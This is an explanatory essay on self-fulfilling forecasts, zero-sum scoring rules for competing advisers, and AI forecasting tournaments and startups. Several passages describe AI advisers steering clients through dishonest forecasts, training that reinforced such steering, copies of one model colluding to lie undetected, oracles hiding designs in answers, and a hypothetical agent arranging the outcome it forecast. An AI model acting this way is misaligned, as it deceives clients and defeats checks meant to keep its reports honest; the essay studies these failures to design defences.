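This formula gives the score of the first of two advisers. Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the advisers' forecasts for the option the client takes, *q* is that option's true chance of success, and *s* is the expected score under an ordinary proper scoring rule. The two advisers' scores always add up to zero.

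If both advisers are honest and the client moves from option 1 to option 2, each adviser's accuracy score improves from −0.693 to −0.562. The difference between the two advisers' scores is zero under both options, so neither gains from the move. The same holds if an option makes the result harder to predict. Once the client has chosen, an adviser can't change its rival's score, so it does best by making its own forecast as accurate as possible.

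The client also needs a rule for when the advisers disagree. In Hudson's main version, the client believes the most favourable forecast for each option and then chooses the option that looks best. The table shows the scores in Othman and Sandholm's example when both advisers report the true 25% for option 2.

| Forecasts for option 1 | Client takes | First adviser's accuracy score | Second adviser's accuracy score | First adviser's final score |
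|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both say 50% | Option 1 | −0.693 | −0.693 | 0 |
| Both say 20% | Option 2 | −0.562 | −0.562 | 0 |
| First says 50%, second says 20% | Option 1 | −0.693 | −0.916 | +0.223 |
| First says 20%, second says 50% | Option 1 | −0.916 | −0.693 | −0.223 |

If both advisers make option 1 look worse than it is, either can gain 0.223 by telling the truth instead. The client will believe the more favourable forecast and take option 1, and the other adviser will be penalised for lying.

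Because the client believes the more favourable forecast, the advisers also have a reason not to both overstate option 2's chance of success. Suppose both say that it is 60%. If one of them switches to the true 25%, the client still believes the other's 60% and takes option 2. The honest adviser then outscores its rival by 0.253.

Hudson's main theorem generalises this argument. It concerns equilibria, where no adviser can improve its expected score by changing only its own forecasts. In every equilibrium, the client takes the option it would choose if it knew the true chances, and all the advisers forecast that option honestly. One such equilibrium is for all the advisers to forecast every option honestly.

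The theorem gives a weaker guarantee for the options the client doesn't take. An adviser gains nothing by lying about them, but isn't directly penalized for it either. A large enough lie is still risky, because a rival can exploit it. If one adviser said that option 2 had a 1% chance, the other could report 51%, lead the client to take it and win by 0.455, even though both forecasts were false. With the logarithmic score, this attack works against any forecast for option 2 below about 8%. With the Brier score, it fails even against a forecast of 0%, so the scoring rule affects how far the client can trust the forecasts for rejected options.

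### Other ways for the client to choose

A client who doesn't want to ignore the less favourable forecast whenever advisers disagree can average the forecasts instead. Hudson proves that this also works with two advisers if the client's preferences meet a standard condition, which holds for anyone who maximises expected utility. With more advisers, averaging can fail. Suppose ten advisers all report a false 1% for option 1 and the true 25% for option 2. If one of them switched to 99% for option 1 and 0% for option 2, the averages would be 10.8% and 22.5%, and the client would still take option 2. No adviser can therefore profit by changing only their own forecasts.

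The 2024 version of Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* shows that averaging works again if groups of advisers can act together. If one adviser's lie would lead the client away from the best option, all the others can jointly correct the average and profit at the liar's expense.

A client could get strictly honest forecasts for every option by always taking an option on which the advisers disagree, if there is one, because any lie might then be tested. This works only if the advisers know the exact chances. Otherwise, even tiny errors would make them disagree about every option, and the client's choice would have nothing to do with what the client wants. A more practical approach is to randomise among the options that the client would be willing to take. Under some conditions on how the client randomises, competing advisers then forecast all of these options honestly. Unlike in Chen and colleagues'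 method, the client never has to risk taking a disastrous option.

Hudson also proves that a symmetric scoring rule must have the zero-sum form if it can lead the client to the best option in this way, whatever consistent preferences the client has. Hudson concludes that developers are unlikely to create the right incentive by accident. This uniqueness theorem doesn't rule out asymmetric rules, such as paying for success.

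### Options that leave something open

Conditional forecasts remove the adviser's influence only if the options are specific enough. In Hudson's example, a diner asks for a forecast for each nearby restaurant without saying what they would order there. The forecast can still affect which dish they choose. If the adviser predicts that they won't enjoy the meal, they might order something cheap.

The bank-run forecast has a similar gap. Suppose a regulator asks how likely a run is if it guarantees deposits and if it doesn't, and a newspaper prints the answers. The questions specify what the regulator does but not how depositors react to the newspaper, so each conditional forecast could still have several fixed points.

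Making the options more specific increases their number, but the client doesn't need to compare every pair. It can split the options in half, ask what will happen if it chooses from each half, and repeat with the better half. With 1,024 possible meals, this takes ten comparisons. Hudson proves that competing advisers remain honest throughout if they anticipate the later choices.

The client can also first ask an adviser to predict which meal the client will choose, then compare that meal with all the others taken together. In theory, this one comparison is enough.

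### Eight options and eight outcomes

Hudson tested zero-sum scoring in a small simulation with eight options, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the circumstances. A neural network with random initial settings determined the true chance of each outcome under each option. A simulated client with random preferences usually chose one of the better-looking options.

Ordinary training does not reward a model for changing the client's choice. Hudson created an incentive to steer by including each forecast's effect on that choice in the training calculation. Some models were trained this way without a rival, and others with a zero-sum rival. In an "exact" version, the rival was a copy that made identical forecasts. In the other version, both forecasts came from one network but differed slightly because a technique called dropout randomly switched off different parts of it for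 each forecast.

The models without a rival became the most accurate about the options the client took. But when Hudson counted all eight options equally, these models' accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply. The client's benefit levelled off at about the same point. With either version of the zero-sum score, accuracy improved on both measures, and the client's benefit kept rising and reached a higher level. The differences were statistically significant.

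The steering reinforced itself during training. When a model forecast an option badly, training pushed the model to keep the client away from that option and discouraged corrections that would have made the client more likely to choose it. Anyone who judged the models only by their forecasts for the chosen options would have preferred the ones that steered.

A second experiment started with models that had already learned to steer. Hudson compared the two zero-sum versions with training that only stopped giving credit for influencing the client's choice. The version with slightly different forecasts reduced steering fastest and furthest and benefited the client most. Its advantage was statistically significant over removing the credit, but not over the exact version. So further training could undo much of the learned steering, at least in this simulation.

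The exact version performed much like removing the credit because, when two forecasts are identical, the difference between their scores is zero for every option. Moving the client from one option to another doesn't change that difference, so only the ordinary training towards accuracy remains. A developer who can leave the credit out of the calculation may therefore gain little from an identical rival. Competition seems more useful for a model that learns from its scores on live decisions, or one that searches for the answer with the best expected score, because the developer can't simply remove the incentive in those cases.

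Hudson found no major changes after switching to the Brier score, averaging the forecasts, using more than two forecasts, or first training the models on historical data. The experiment used a toy environment and models that didn't reason about each other, so it is weak evidence about more capable advisers.

### Copies that lie together

Two advisers can't both raise their scores by colluding, even by taking turns over many decisions, because their scores add up to zero. But if they share some other goal, they can collude to pursue it without lowering their scores. Suppose option 2 serves that goal. If both report 20% for option 1, the client takes option 2 and each adviser scores zero, as they would have if both had been honest.

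The theorem rules this out by assuming that each adviser treats the other's forecast as fixed. An adviser that reasons this way will break the agreement to gain 0.223. Two copies of one model might reason differently. If each expects the other to make the same choice, it considers only the first two rows of the table, where both tell the truth or both lie. Its score is zero in both cases, so it has no incentive to choose one over the other. The counterfactual oracles that help each other by hiding designs in their answers rely on the same kind of reasoning.

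Hudson's training method treats the rival's forecast as fixed when it adjusts the model, even if the rival is an exact copy. This favours honesty during training, but it doesn't determine how a capable model would reason about its copy afterwards. Advisers from different developers might find it harder to coordinate, but they would be less likely to know the same things.

### When one adviser knows more

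The main theorem assumes that every adviser knows the true chance of every outcome under every option. If one adviser knows more about an option than its rival does, it can expect to win by more when the client takes that option, so it again has a reason to steer the client toward it.

Suppose the first adviser knows both options' chances of success in Othman and Sandholm's example, while the second honestly but wrongly forecasts a 45% chance for option 2 instead of 25%. A client who averages the forecasts is then vulnerable to the original lie. If the first adviser reports 10% for option 1 and the true 25% for option 2, the averages are 30% and 35%. The client takes option 2, and the first adviser wins by 0.086. Its only lie was about option 1, which can't be checked because the client didn't take that option.

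A client who believes the more favourable forecast would be safe in this case, because they would accept the second adviser's honest 50% for option 1. But if the second adviser thinks option 2 has only a 5% chance, the first can report 51% for it, which leads the client to take it. Both forecasts are wrong, but the first adviser's scores better by 0.084. The client ends up with the worse option and believes its chance of success is twice what it really is.

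Hudson considers the assumption of equal knowledge less worrying when the forecasts come from two copies of one model, because their knowledge is more equal. The version of the experiment with dropout offers some support, since small disagreements didn't lead to dishonesty. But these disagreements were random and neither forecast had a lasting advantage, so the experiment didn't test an adviser that always knows more about certain options. Using copies also makes coordinated lying easier. Hudson leaves the case of different information for future work.

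### Conditional markets since 2025

Two papers from 2026 suggest that the basic difficulty remains. One of them, *Carroll Mechanisms*, says that making real decisions with anything like a prediction market is a hard problem. It cites Othman and Sandholm's finding that a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision can sometimes profit by causing the worse option to win.

The paper also considers "self-resolving" markets, which pay traders without verifying an outcome. These might help with options that nobody takes, since their results never become known. But the paper concludes that such markets reward the truth only if the traders have a common prior, meaning that they held the same beliefs before receiving any private information. This requirement is weaker than Hudson's, which rules out private information altogether, but real traders may not meet it either.

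*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) treats random choice, proxies and zero-sum scoring as interchangeable parts for building a test that an adviser's report can't distort. A client who already has such a test can score a recommendation whether or not they follow it. For example, a small investor who asks which of ten shares to buy can look up all ten prices a month later, but a hospital can't look up how its patients would have done on a different treatment.

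## AI forecasters in tournaments, markets and government

Hedge funds now buy forecasts from AI startups, and at least one startup has worked for the British government. The startups' systems are language models that search the news and estimate probabilities. They are much less powerful than the newspaper's AI in the bank-run example, which predicted readers' reactions exactly, and professional human forecasters beat them easily as recently as spring 2025.

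### The Metaculus Cup and the professionals

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs the Metaculus Cup, in which people and AI systems forecast real events over about four months. Those who stay closest to the right answer for longest get the most points. The summer 2026 questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems came first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, and that no AI had won the Cup before. The startup Mantic came second to a bot called laertes, according to CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026). Jeffrey Liang, who developed laertes, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

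The humans in the Cup weren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. Between January and April 2026, Metaculus ran a stricter comparison in which ten professionals answered 99 of the same questions as the bots. The bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts, so they couldn't copy them. Metaculus then combined the forecasts of some of the best bots into one team forecast and did the same for the professionals.

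The bot team scored −1.25 on a scale where zero is a draw, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. It had scored −20.03 in the previous tournament in spring 2025. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but when the bots won, they often won by larger margins. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still scored higher than every bot.

Metaculus isn't fully independent of the companies whose models it tests. Donations from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI help cover entrants' costs for running models in its summer bot tournament (Metaculus, 2026). But its figures are better evidence than a startup's account of its own product.

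### ForecastBench and the market price

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. Some of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and the rest are generated from databases of information such as share prices and economic statistics. Epoch AI points out that models can't have learned the answers in training, because nobody knows them yet.

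In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* ranked a system from Cassi AI first among the AI entrants. If that system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed, in the same direction, about 41% of the time. For the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was between 14% and 16%. None of these gaps is strong evidence that the systems and superforecasters differ in accuracy, but that doesn't prove they are equally accurate.

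The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024. The institute uses statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer systems, and it acknowledges that this method becomes less reliable over time. It plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to measuring constantly improving systems against a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the answer because it sells forecasts by human superforecasters, but the institute lists the same weakness among its own caveats.

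The market questions have another problem, because ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked how many entrants improved on it. By 11 August, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters. Among those with enough resolved market questions to judge, 442 had scored worse than they would have by repeating the price, and none had clearly beaten it once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. The two that came closest were Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median forecast.

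The best AI systems are roughly as good as very good human forecasters on questions that resolve within months, which is accurate enough to give clients a reason to act on the forecasts. AI forecasts are also now cheap. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch, another startup, takes ten minutes and charges a few dollars.

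### How developers build the systems

Most of these systems do research before forecasting. For a question about whether the United States would attack Venezuela before 2026, Mantic's search agents would look for news of a military build-up, statements by President Trump and information on Venezuela's economy. A second model reads a summary of this research and estimates the probability. The research can be thorough. A system from the startup Preseen read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with Preseen.

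Developers usually combine several estimates. Mantic found that its best combination of five forecasts took two from a model it had trained and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Combining forecasts helps most when the models make different mistakes, and Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 were so alike that neither added much to the other. Metaculus found that teams of two to ten bots did about equally well, but much larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots.

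Mantic's *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, published by Thinking Machines Lab, explains how Mantic trained its own model. It started with gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download, and about 10,000 questions about whether an event would happen by a certain date. The events dated from August 2024 to December 2025, after the model's knowledge ended, so Mantic knew the answers but the model didn't. Mantic did the research for each question in advance, had the model make eight forecasts and reinforced the ones with better Brier scores.

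On a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's. This is the company's own test, and Thinking Machines Lab has invested in Mantic.

### Where the score could depend on the forecast

Mantic trained its model on events that were already over, so the model got no reward for influencing them. The same applies to *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), which used a smaller model and questions from a prediction market. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025) uses questions generated from old news. *AlphaBet* (2026) trains forecasting agents on resolved questions and includes a proof that honest forecasts maximise the expected reward.

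Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) are an exception because, in *FutureWorld*, they train models on events that haven't happened yet. At eight each evening, their program gives a model a batch of questions that should have answers the next day, such as whether the high in Dallas will be 84–85°F. The model must search the web at least once before it gives a probability. The following evening, the program looks up the outcomes, calculates the Brier scores and adjusts the model. In one five-day period, the program discarded about 36% of the questions because no answer was available in time. Over eight days of training, three small models became more accurate and better calibrated.

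Here the forecast does come before the event, but the model has almost no way to influence the outcome. It can only search the web, and the program just stores its forecast until the outcome is known.

Even if people read the forecasts, this training would give little reward for exaggerating. The model makes four forecasts for each question, all scored against the same outcome, and training reinforces those that score better than the others. Suppose three forecasts for the concert are 60%, the fourth is 100%, and the newspaper prints their average, 70%. The true chance of a sell-out is then 65%. The expected Brier score is 0.23 for each forecast of 60% and 0.35 for the forecast of 100%, so training discourages the exaggeration. If the newspaper instead printed each forecast for a different concert, 100% would again score better than 60%, and training would favour exaggeration.

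Whether reinforcement learning on live questions rewards a model for influencing events through its forecasts depends on whether the competing forecasts are scored against the same outcome. Using the same outcome would give less protection if the model could do more than search. If the model could email the concert's promoter during one of its four attempts and arrange a sell-out, it could also forecast 100% in that attempt and beat the other three.

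Clients and developers can also use live results after training to choose between systems. In simulations, Krueger and colleagues found that this kind of selection can favour systems that exploit their influence. A bot in the Metaculus Cup probably has very little influence to exploit for now, since its forecast for Brent crude is unlikely to change many oil traders' minds.

### Trading on a forecast

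A forecast can affect far more people once somebody trades on it. On a prediction market such as Kalshi, a contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so people read a price of 40 cents as a 40% chance.

Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch has made 6% since June on an initial $100,000 by betting on Kalshi when its AI's forecast differs from the market's. One of Preseen's founders turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. One exceptional account is weak evidence of how AI traders do on average, and Preseen didn't make the top five in the Cup.

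Other clients trade in ordinary financial markets. Preseen's other founder, Veniamin Veselovsky, told Hürriyet Daily News that hedge funds are usually the quickest to buy. Toby Shevlane, who runs Mantic, said AI forecasting is "probably already having a small impact" on markets because some of Mantic's customers use it when they trade. Both men sell forecasts, and neither estimated how much AI forecasting had moved prices.

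A trade can influence an event if other people act on the new price. Suppose contracts that pay $1 if a bank fails cost 35 cents, and an AI forecasts a 50% chance of failure. A hedge fund buys 10,000 contracts at an average of 40 cents, which pushes the price up to 45 cents. If the forecast is right, the fund can expect $5,000 back for the $4,000 it spent. But depositors who follow the market see the apparent risk rise from 35% to 45%. If some of them withdraw their money and the true chance of failure rises to 60%, the fund's expected profit rises from $1,000 to $2,000.

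The newspaper in the bank-run example could score well with or without a run, but a fund that keeps its contracts profits only if the bank fails. The fund could also sell its contracts at the higher price before anyone knows whether the bank will fail, and so profit from changing people's expectations even if the bank is never in danger.

Oesterheld and colleagues found that small traders do best by treating the event as given, which is somewhat reassuring. The finding applies better to busy markets than to obscure ones, where a few thousand dollars might move the price a lot.

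A trader could also influence the outcome directly. One of Han and colleagues' test questions is which words Google will say on its next earnings call, with options including "Anthropic", "Banana" and "CAPTCHA". Whoever writes the script can decide the answer, so a trader who could sway the writer would be nearly certain to win. A question about the temperature in Dallas would be much harder to manipulate.

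Neither Hindustan Times nor Hürriyet Daily News reports that FutureSearch or Preseen caused an event it had bet on. The two traders' profits don't show whether they did, because a trader who predicted an event and one who caused it would have the same trading record. An investigator would need to know what each trader did outside the market to tell them apart.

### Companies and governments as clients

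Mantic also provides a large American company with likely scenarios for regulation in its industry. If the company only redesigns a product to comply with a predicted rule, the forecast probably won't affect whether the rule passes, but if the company lobbies against the rule, the forecast may be self-defeating.

Suppose Mantic correctly forecasts a 70% chance that the rule will pass if the company does nothing, and the company's lobbying then reduces the chance to 40%. The forecast's expected Brier score worsens from 0.21 to 0.33 because the company acted on the prediction. The available accounts don't describe what the company did with its scenarios.

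Even less is public about AI forecasting in the British government. Hürriyet Daily News reports that Mantic has worked for the government but doesn't name a department, a question or a decision. Mantic declined to name its customers to CNA, although one of its investors said that some companies and government agencies had already integrated its AI. These reports don't give enough detail to trace any of Mantic's forecasts to an event.

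A government could strongly influence the events it asks an AI to forecast. Suppose the AI forecasts a fuel shortage. Officials may prevent the shortage by quietly releasing reserves, but if they announce the forecast, drivers may rush to fill their tanks and cause one.

Clients who have to choose between options need conditional forecasts, and the Cup results don't show that AI systems are good at these. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year earlier and found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts consulted for the post thought the systems had improved but were still behind top superforecasters.

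According to the blog, even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. If a party tends to win elections when the economy is already weak, its victory predicts a weak economy even if its policies do no harm. The institute is using the strategy game Freeciv to measure how well AI systems can separate cause from correlation, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

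### Experiments that nobody runs

AI research offers a clearer example of how a client's choice can hide a forecasting error. A laboratory with more ideas than computing power can ask a model which experiments are worth running. If the model wrongly forecasts that an idea will fail, the laboratory won't try it and won't discover the mistake. Othman and Sandholm's client had the same problem with the option the adviser talked down, but the laboratory can have it even when the forecast is honest.

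Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, avoided the problem by trying every idea. They had models propose 288 changes to machine learning programs, asked five models to predict the effect of each change, and compared the predictions with what happened. (They left 19 ideas out of the analysis, because the run failed or a model gave no usable prediction.)

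Predictions from Claude Opus 5.5, the best predictor, explained 49% of the variance in the results, and those from GPT-6 Astra explained 38%. In 82% of cases, Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether a change would help or hurt. Bansal and colleagues estimate that a laboratory that ran only Opus 5.5's top-rated idea would get about 70% of the improvement the best idea would give.

All five models underestimated the size of large changes. When an idea improved a program by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted about 1.2. A laboratory that ran only ideas with a predicted improvement of at least 1.5 would therefore tend to reject such an idea, so these errors could affect which research gets done. The models didn't favour their own ideas, which suggests that the errors weren't attempts to steer the research.

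### Published forecasts

AI forecasts can also influence people who aren't clients. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes probabilities from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch next to those of experts and the Metaculus community, along with the AI systems' reasoning. Readers might change how they vote, donate or invest. The reasoning could make the forecasts more persuasive than probabilities alone.

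Early in the summer Cup, Mantic gave Abelardo De La Espriella about a 40% chance of winning Colombia's presidential election, when the consensus was about 30%. He won. A higher published forecast might encourage a candidate's supporters or make them complacent, but one result isn't enough to tell whether this one did either. The simplest explanation is that Mantic judged his chances better or was lucky.

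Forecasts also can't influence events unless people take them seriously. "Telling the Future" suggests that working out how to use accurate forecasts may be a bigger challenge than producing them. If so, many forecasts probably have no effect because nobody acts on them.

### When forecasters read each other's prices

AI forecasters can also influence one another. Han and colleagues let their models look at prediction markets while researching a question, and note that other developers generally allow this too. If AI systems trade on those markets, the prices a model finds will partly reflect other models' forecasts.

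Suppose an AI's trades push a market price from 40% to 50%. A second AI's research suggests 40%, but it averages this with the price and forecasts 45%. Somebody who sees both numbers may think two sources independently put the chance well above 40%, when the second AI's forecast is above 40% only because of the first AI's trades. If the second AI's owner then trades on its forecast, the price will come to reflect the research of both. But a third AI that reads both the price and the second forecast may count the first AI's opinion twice.

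The effect on training depends on what developers use from the market. Turtel and colleagues took their questions from a market but rewarded forecasts for matching the outcome, so a model that copies a wrong price will lose reward when the event resolves. This correction fails if people believed the price and made it come true, because the outcome will then match the price and the next model trained on it will learn that the price was reliable.

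Benchmarks that use market prices face a related problem. ForecastBench's market questions now compare each entrant with a price set by many traders, but Veselovsky expects AI systems to dominate prediction markets soon. If he is right, an AI that matches the price may only be matching other AIs, and the comparison will be a weaker test of how it would do against people.

Research on how often AI forecasts influence the events they predict has barely started. An August 2026 survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues), lists this feedback as a subject for future work. A forecasting platform could measure part of it by publishing a random half of its AI forecasts and keeping the rest secret until the events are over. If publishing a forecast raised the chance of an event from 50% to 52%, the platform would need roughly 10,000 questions in each half to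 have a good chance of detecting the effect, far more than the 297 in Metaculus's spring tournament for bots.

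## What accuracy shows about an adviser whose forecasts are followed

People often choose advisers by reputation, which is a poor guide to forecasting skill. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics over about two decades. In 2005 he reported that the experts with the highest media profiles tended to be less accurate than the rest. He and the Forecasting Research Institute, which he helped to found, favour scoring forecasts instead. Anyone can calculate a Brier score, and a forecaster can't explain it away afterwards. A good score is also hard to get without skill when the forecaster can't influence the outcomes. Someone who tossed a coin to call 20 evenly balanced elections would get them all right about once in a million attempts.

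King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, accept that a track record may be the best available check on a system that is too complicated to understand. They argue that this check fails for self-fulfilling predictions, which can come true even if the forecaster made a mistake.

### Three advisers and a fuel shortage

Suppose a country has a 50% chance of a fuel shortage next month if nobody forecasts one, and three advisers know this. Anna forecasts 50%, and nobody changes their plans. Ben forecasts 90% on television, drivers rush to fill their tanks, and the chance rises to 90%. Clara warns ministers that the chance is 80%, they release reserves, and the chance falls to 20%.

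| Adviser | Forecast | True chance after people react | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Ben | 90% | 90% | 0.09 |
| Clara | 80% | 20% | 0.52 |

Ben gets the best score, although he knew no more than Anna and made a shortage much more likely. Clara prevented most of the danger but gets a worse score than someone who always forecasts 50%.

This example proves that a forecaster can score better without knowing more or giving better advice, but it doesn't show how often this happens. It assumes that people react exactly as described, that a shortage is bad and that releasing reserves costs little. If the event were a town reaching its vaccination target, Ben's forecasts would have done good and Clara's would have done harm, but their scores would be the same. The scores are averages over many similar months. In any one month, Ben scores 0.01 if there is a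 shortage and 0.81 if there isn't.

Ben's forecast was correct once he had announced it. Clara's was wrong both before and after the ministers acted, because she exaggerated. She could have told them that the chance was 50% if they did nothing and 20% if they released reserves. If that had persuaded them to release reserves, she would have been honest and just as useful, with an expected score of 0.16. Ben's 0.09 would still have been better, so Clara's dishonesty doesn't fully explain the difference in their scores.

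### Mistakes that look like successes

King and Mertens imagine a city whose software predicts where crime will be high. A bug has made the predictions essentially random, but nobody knows. Captain Deployment sends extra officers to the predicted hotspots, where they record more crime, so the predictions seem to come true. Captain Rotation changes which officers patrol the hotspots but not how many, and finds no more crime there than elsewhere. Captain Avoidance sends officers away from the hotspots to spare them stress, and the police record less crime there.

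Suppose the software gives every hotspot an 80% chance of a recorded crime on a given night. If officers record one on 80% of nights under Captain Deployment, 50% under Captain Rotation and 20% under Captain Avoidance, the same worthless forecasts have expected Brier scores of 0.16, 0.34 and 0.52. The two captains with poor scores have a reason to look for the bug, but Captain Deployment has none. King and Mertens call her situation "errors without error signals".

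The residents of her hotspots may have committed no more crimes than before. Extra patrols can change what the police record without changing what people do, just as a teacher who expects a pupil to do well may mark the pupil's essay generously. A forecaster can therefore benefit from influencing how clients measure an event, even if she cannot influence the event itself.

Random predictions have also appeared to come true in a real school. In an experiment described in 1968, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson told teachers that a test had identified children who would soon make remarkable intellectual gains. They had actually picked about 20% of the pupils at random. Eight months later, those pupils' IQ scores had risen significantly more than the others'. Later researchers have disputed the size of this effect, but none of it could have come from the forecasters' insight into the pupils.

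A good record can also make people trust a forecaster more, which improves the record further. Suppose Ben forecasts a 90% chance of a shortage every month, and the true chance is 50% if no drivers act on his forecast, 70% if half do and 90% if all do. His expected Brier score improves from 0.41 to 0.25, then 0.09, as his audience grows. A client would see Ben's record steadily improve even though he had learned nothing about predicting shortages.

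King and Mertens call this a credibility feedback loop. They point out that people may start to follow a forecast for many reasons besides the evidence, such as that the forecaster sounds expert, other people are following the forecast, or no other forecast is available. Once the forecast comes true, people's original reason for trusting it seems justified, even if that reason was a prejudice.

### What a client can infer from a good record

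Suppose Anna has an excellent record on questions she couldn't affect, and a government then starts to act on her forecasts. Whether she stays accurate depends on how strongly people react. If she announces the chance an event would have without a forecast, and the announcement moves that chance by five percentage points, the gap adds only 0.0025 to her expected penalty. A shift of 40 points adds 0.16. The hospital's radiotherapy model, for example, was right about patients with fast-growing tumours until the hospital used it. To stay accurate when the reaction is strong, Anna would have to predict the reaction too, and her old record doesn't show whether she can.

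A good record on questions beyond an adviser's reach is also evidence of honesty. A proper scoring rule penalises every misstatement there, so an adviser who regularly shaded the truth would score worse than one who knew the same things and reported them honestly. (Calibration alone is weaker evidence, because a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything about individual cases.)

This inference can fail once the forecasts affect events. In the bank-run example, the false forecast of 100% scored better than any of the honest ones, and Othman and Sandholm's adviser could lie undetected about the rejected option. A bad score isn't good evidence of dishonesty either, because an honest warning can score badly when people heed it. A client who knows that the adviser's influence is weak can still put a limit on how far a forecast is from the truth. By Oesterheld and colleagues' formula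 for two outcomes, if changing the forecast by one percentage point moves the event's probability by at most a tenth of a point, an adviser who maximises the Brier score will give a forecast within five points of the truth.

Accuracy is most reliable as a sign of good advice when the client's decision doesn't affect the event. A farmer deciding when to harvest wants to know whether it will rain, and harvesting won't change the weather. Even then, accuracy helps only if the forecast is about something that matters to the decision.

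If the client can prevent the event, scoring advisers for accuracy can discourage useful warnings. Suppose ministers release more reserves the higher Clara's forecast is, and the chance of a shortage is therefore 50% minus three-eighths of her forecast. Her warning of 80% leaves the chance at 20%. But the only forecast that is still correct after ministers respond to it is about 36%, and the one with the best expected Brier score is about 39%, which leaves a 35% chance of a shortage. A ministry that chose advisers by their scores would therefore favour milder warnings and get more shortages.

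Part of the problem is that the ministry bases the size of its response on a single number, so it doesn't follow that the ministry should want exaggerated warnings. It could ask for a forecast under each policy, as long as it guarded against dishonest forecasts for the policies it rejects. For medical models, van Amsterdam and colleagues argue that evaluation should focus on treatment decisions and patients' outcomes, not just predictive accuracy.

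### Sealed forecasts and random disclosure

A client can find out what an adviser knows by keeping some forecasts sealed until the events are over and scoring only those. If nobody had read the three advisers' forecasts, the chance of a shortage would have stayed at 50% in every case.

| Adviser | Score when sealed | Change caused by people's reaction | Score when published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
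| Ben | 0.41 | −0.32 | 0.09 |
| Clara | 0.34 | +0.18 | 0.52 |

Ben now has the worst score and Anna the best. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) splits a model's error in the same way, into the model's error in the world before anyone used it and the amount by which its use raises or lowers that error.

The adviser must not know in advance which forecasts the client will seal. Otherwise Ben could say 50% on the sealed questions and 90% on the public ones. The client can prevent this by deciding at random whether to seal each forecast after receiving it, as in the counterfactual oracle. If the events were independent and each had a 50% chance, about 50 sealed forecasts would usually be enough to tell Ben's score from Anna's.

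However, a sealed score can be unfair to an honest adviser. If Ben was estimating how likely a shortage would be after drivers heard his forecast, 90% was correct, and he is penalised for answering a different question. The client therefore has to say whether the forecast should assume publication or secrecy. It could also ask for one forecast of each kind and score whichever applies.

The same random draw can show how the adviser affects events. Shortages would follow 90% of Ben's published forecasts but only 50% of his sealed ones. They would follow 20% of Clara's published forecasts and 50% of her sealed ones, so publishing her forecasts reduces shortages, a benefit her Brier score doesn't show. About 20 forecasts in each group would usually be enough to detect Ben's effect, and about 40 to detect Clara's. Most real effects are probably much smaller, and detecting them would take far more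 forecasts.

In an experiment with five conditions, Bauer and Gill (2023) found that showing people their own algorithmic scores, when those scores were badly wrong, moved their behaviour towards the scores. An accuracy check done afterwards would therefore have made the algorithm look more accurate than it was.

Random disclosure is obviously risky when the forecast is a warning. A government that believed Clara couldn't reasonably ignore half of her warnings as an experiment. King and Mertens note that practical decisions often can't wait for a controlled study. Such a study would also fail to detect a forecast's influence if the forecast helped cause something that would have happened anyway. In their example, a teacher gives a pupil harder work because of a favourable forecast, and the pupil succeeds as a result. Without the forecast, the pupil would have found some other motivation and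 still succeeded.

### Evidence from ordinary records

If a client can't hide any forecasts, it can still score the questions whose outcomes the adviser could have affected separately from the rest. Suppose Ben has an average score of 0.25 on 80 questions about foreign elections and 0.09 on 20 questions about fuel shortages at home. His overall average is 0.218, which might look like modest skill, but all of his apparent skill comes from the fuel questions, whose outcomes he could have affected.

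That doesn't prove that Ben caused the shortages, because he might know more about fuel, or shortages might be easier to predict. A client could compare him with a forecaster who answers the same questions but has no audience and can't see his forecasts. If Ben does better than that forecaster only on questions he could affect, influence becomes a more likely explanation. Somebody still has to decide which questions he could affect, and he may have influence that nobody thought of.

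A client could also check whether forecasts lean towards 0% and 100%. As with the lender's risk score, an adviser seeking the best Brier score will lean that way if its forecasts are self-fulfilling, and towards 50% if they are self-defeating. The lean towards 50% is why Clara's best-scoring forecast is 39% when the true chance is 35%.

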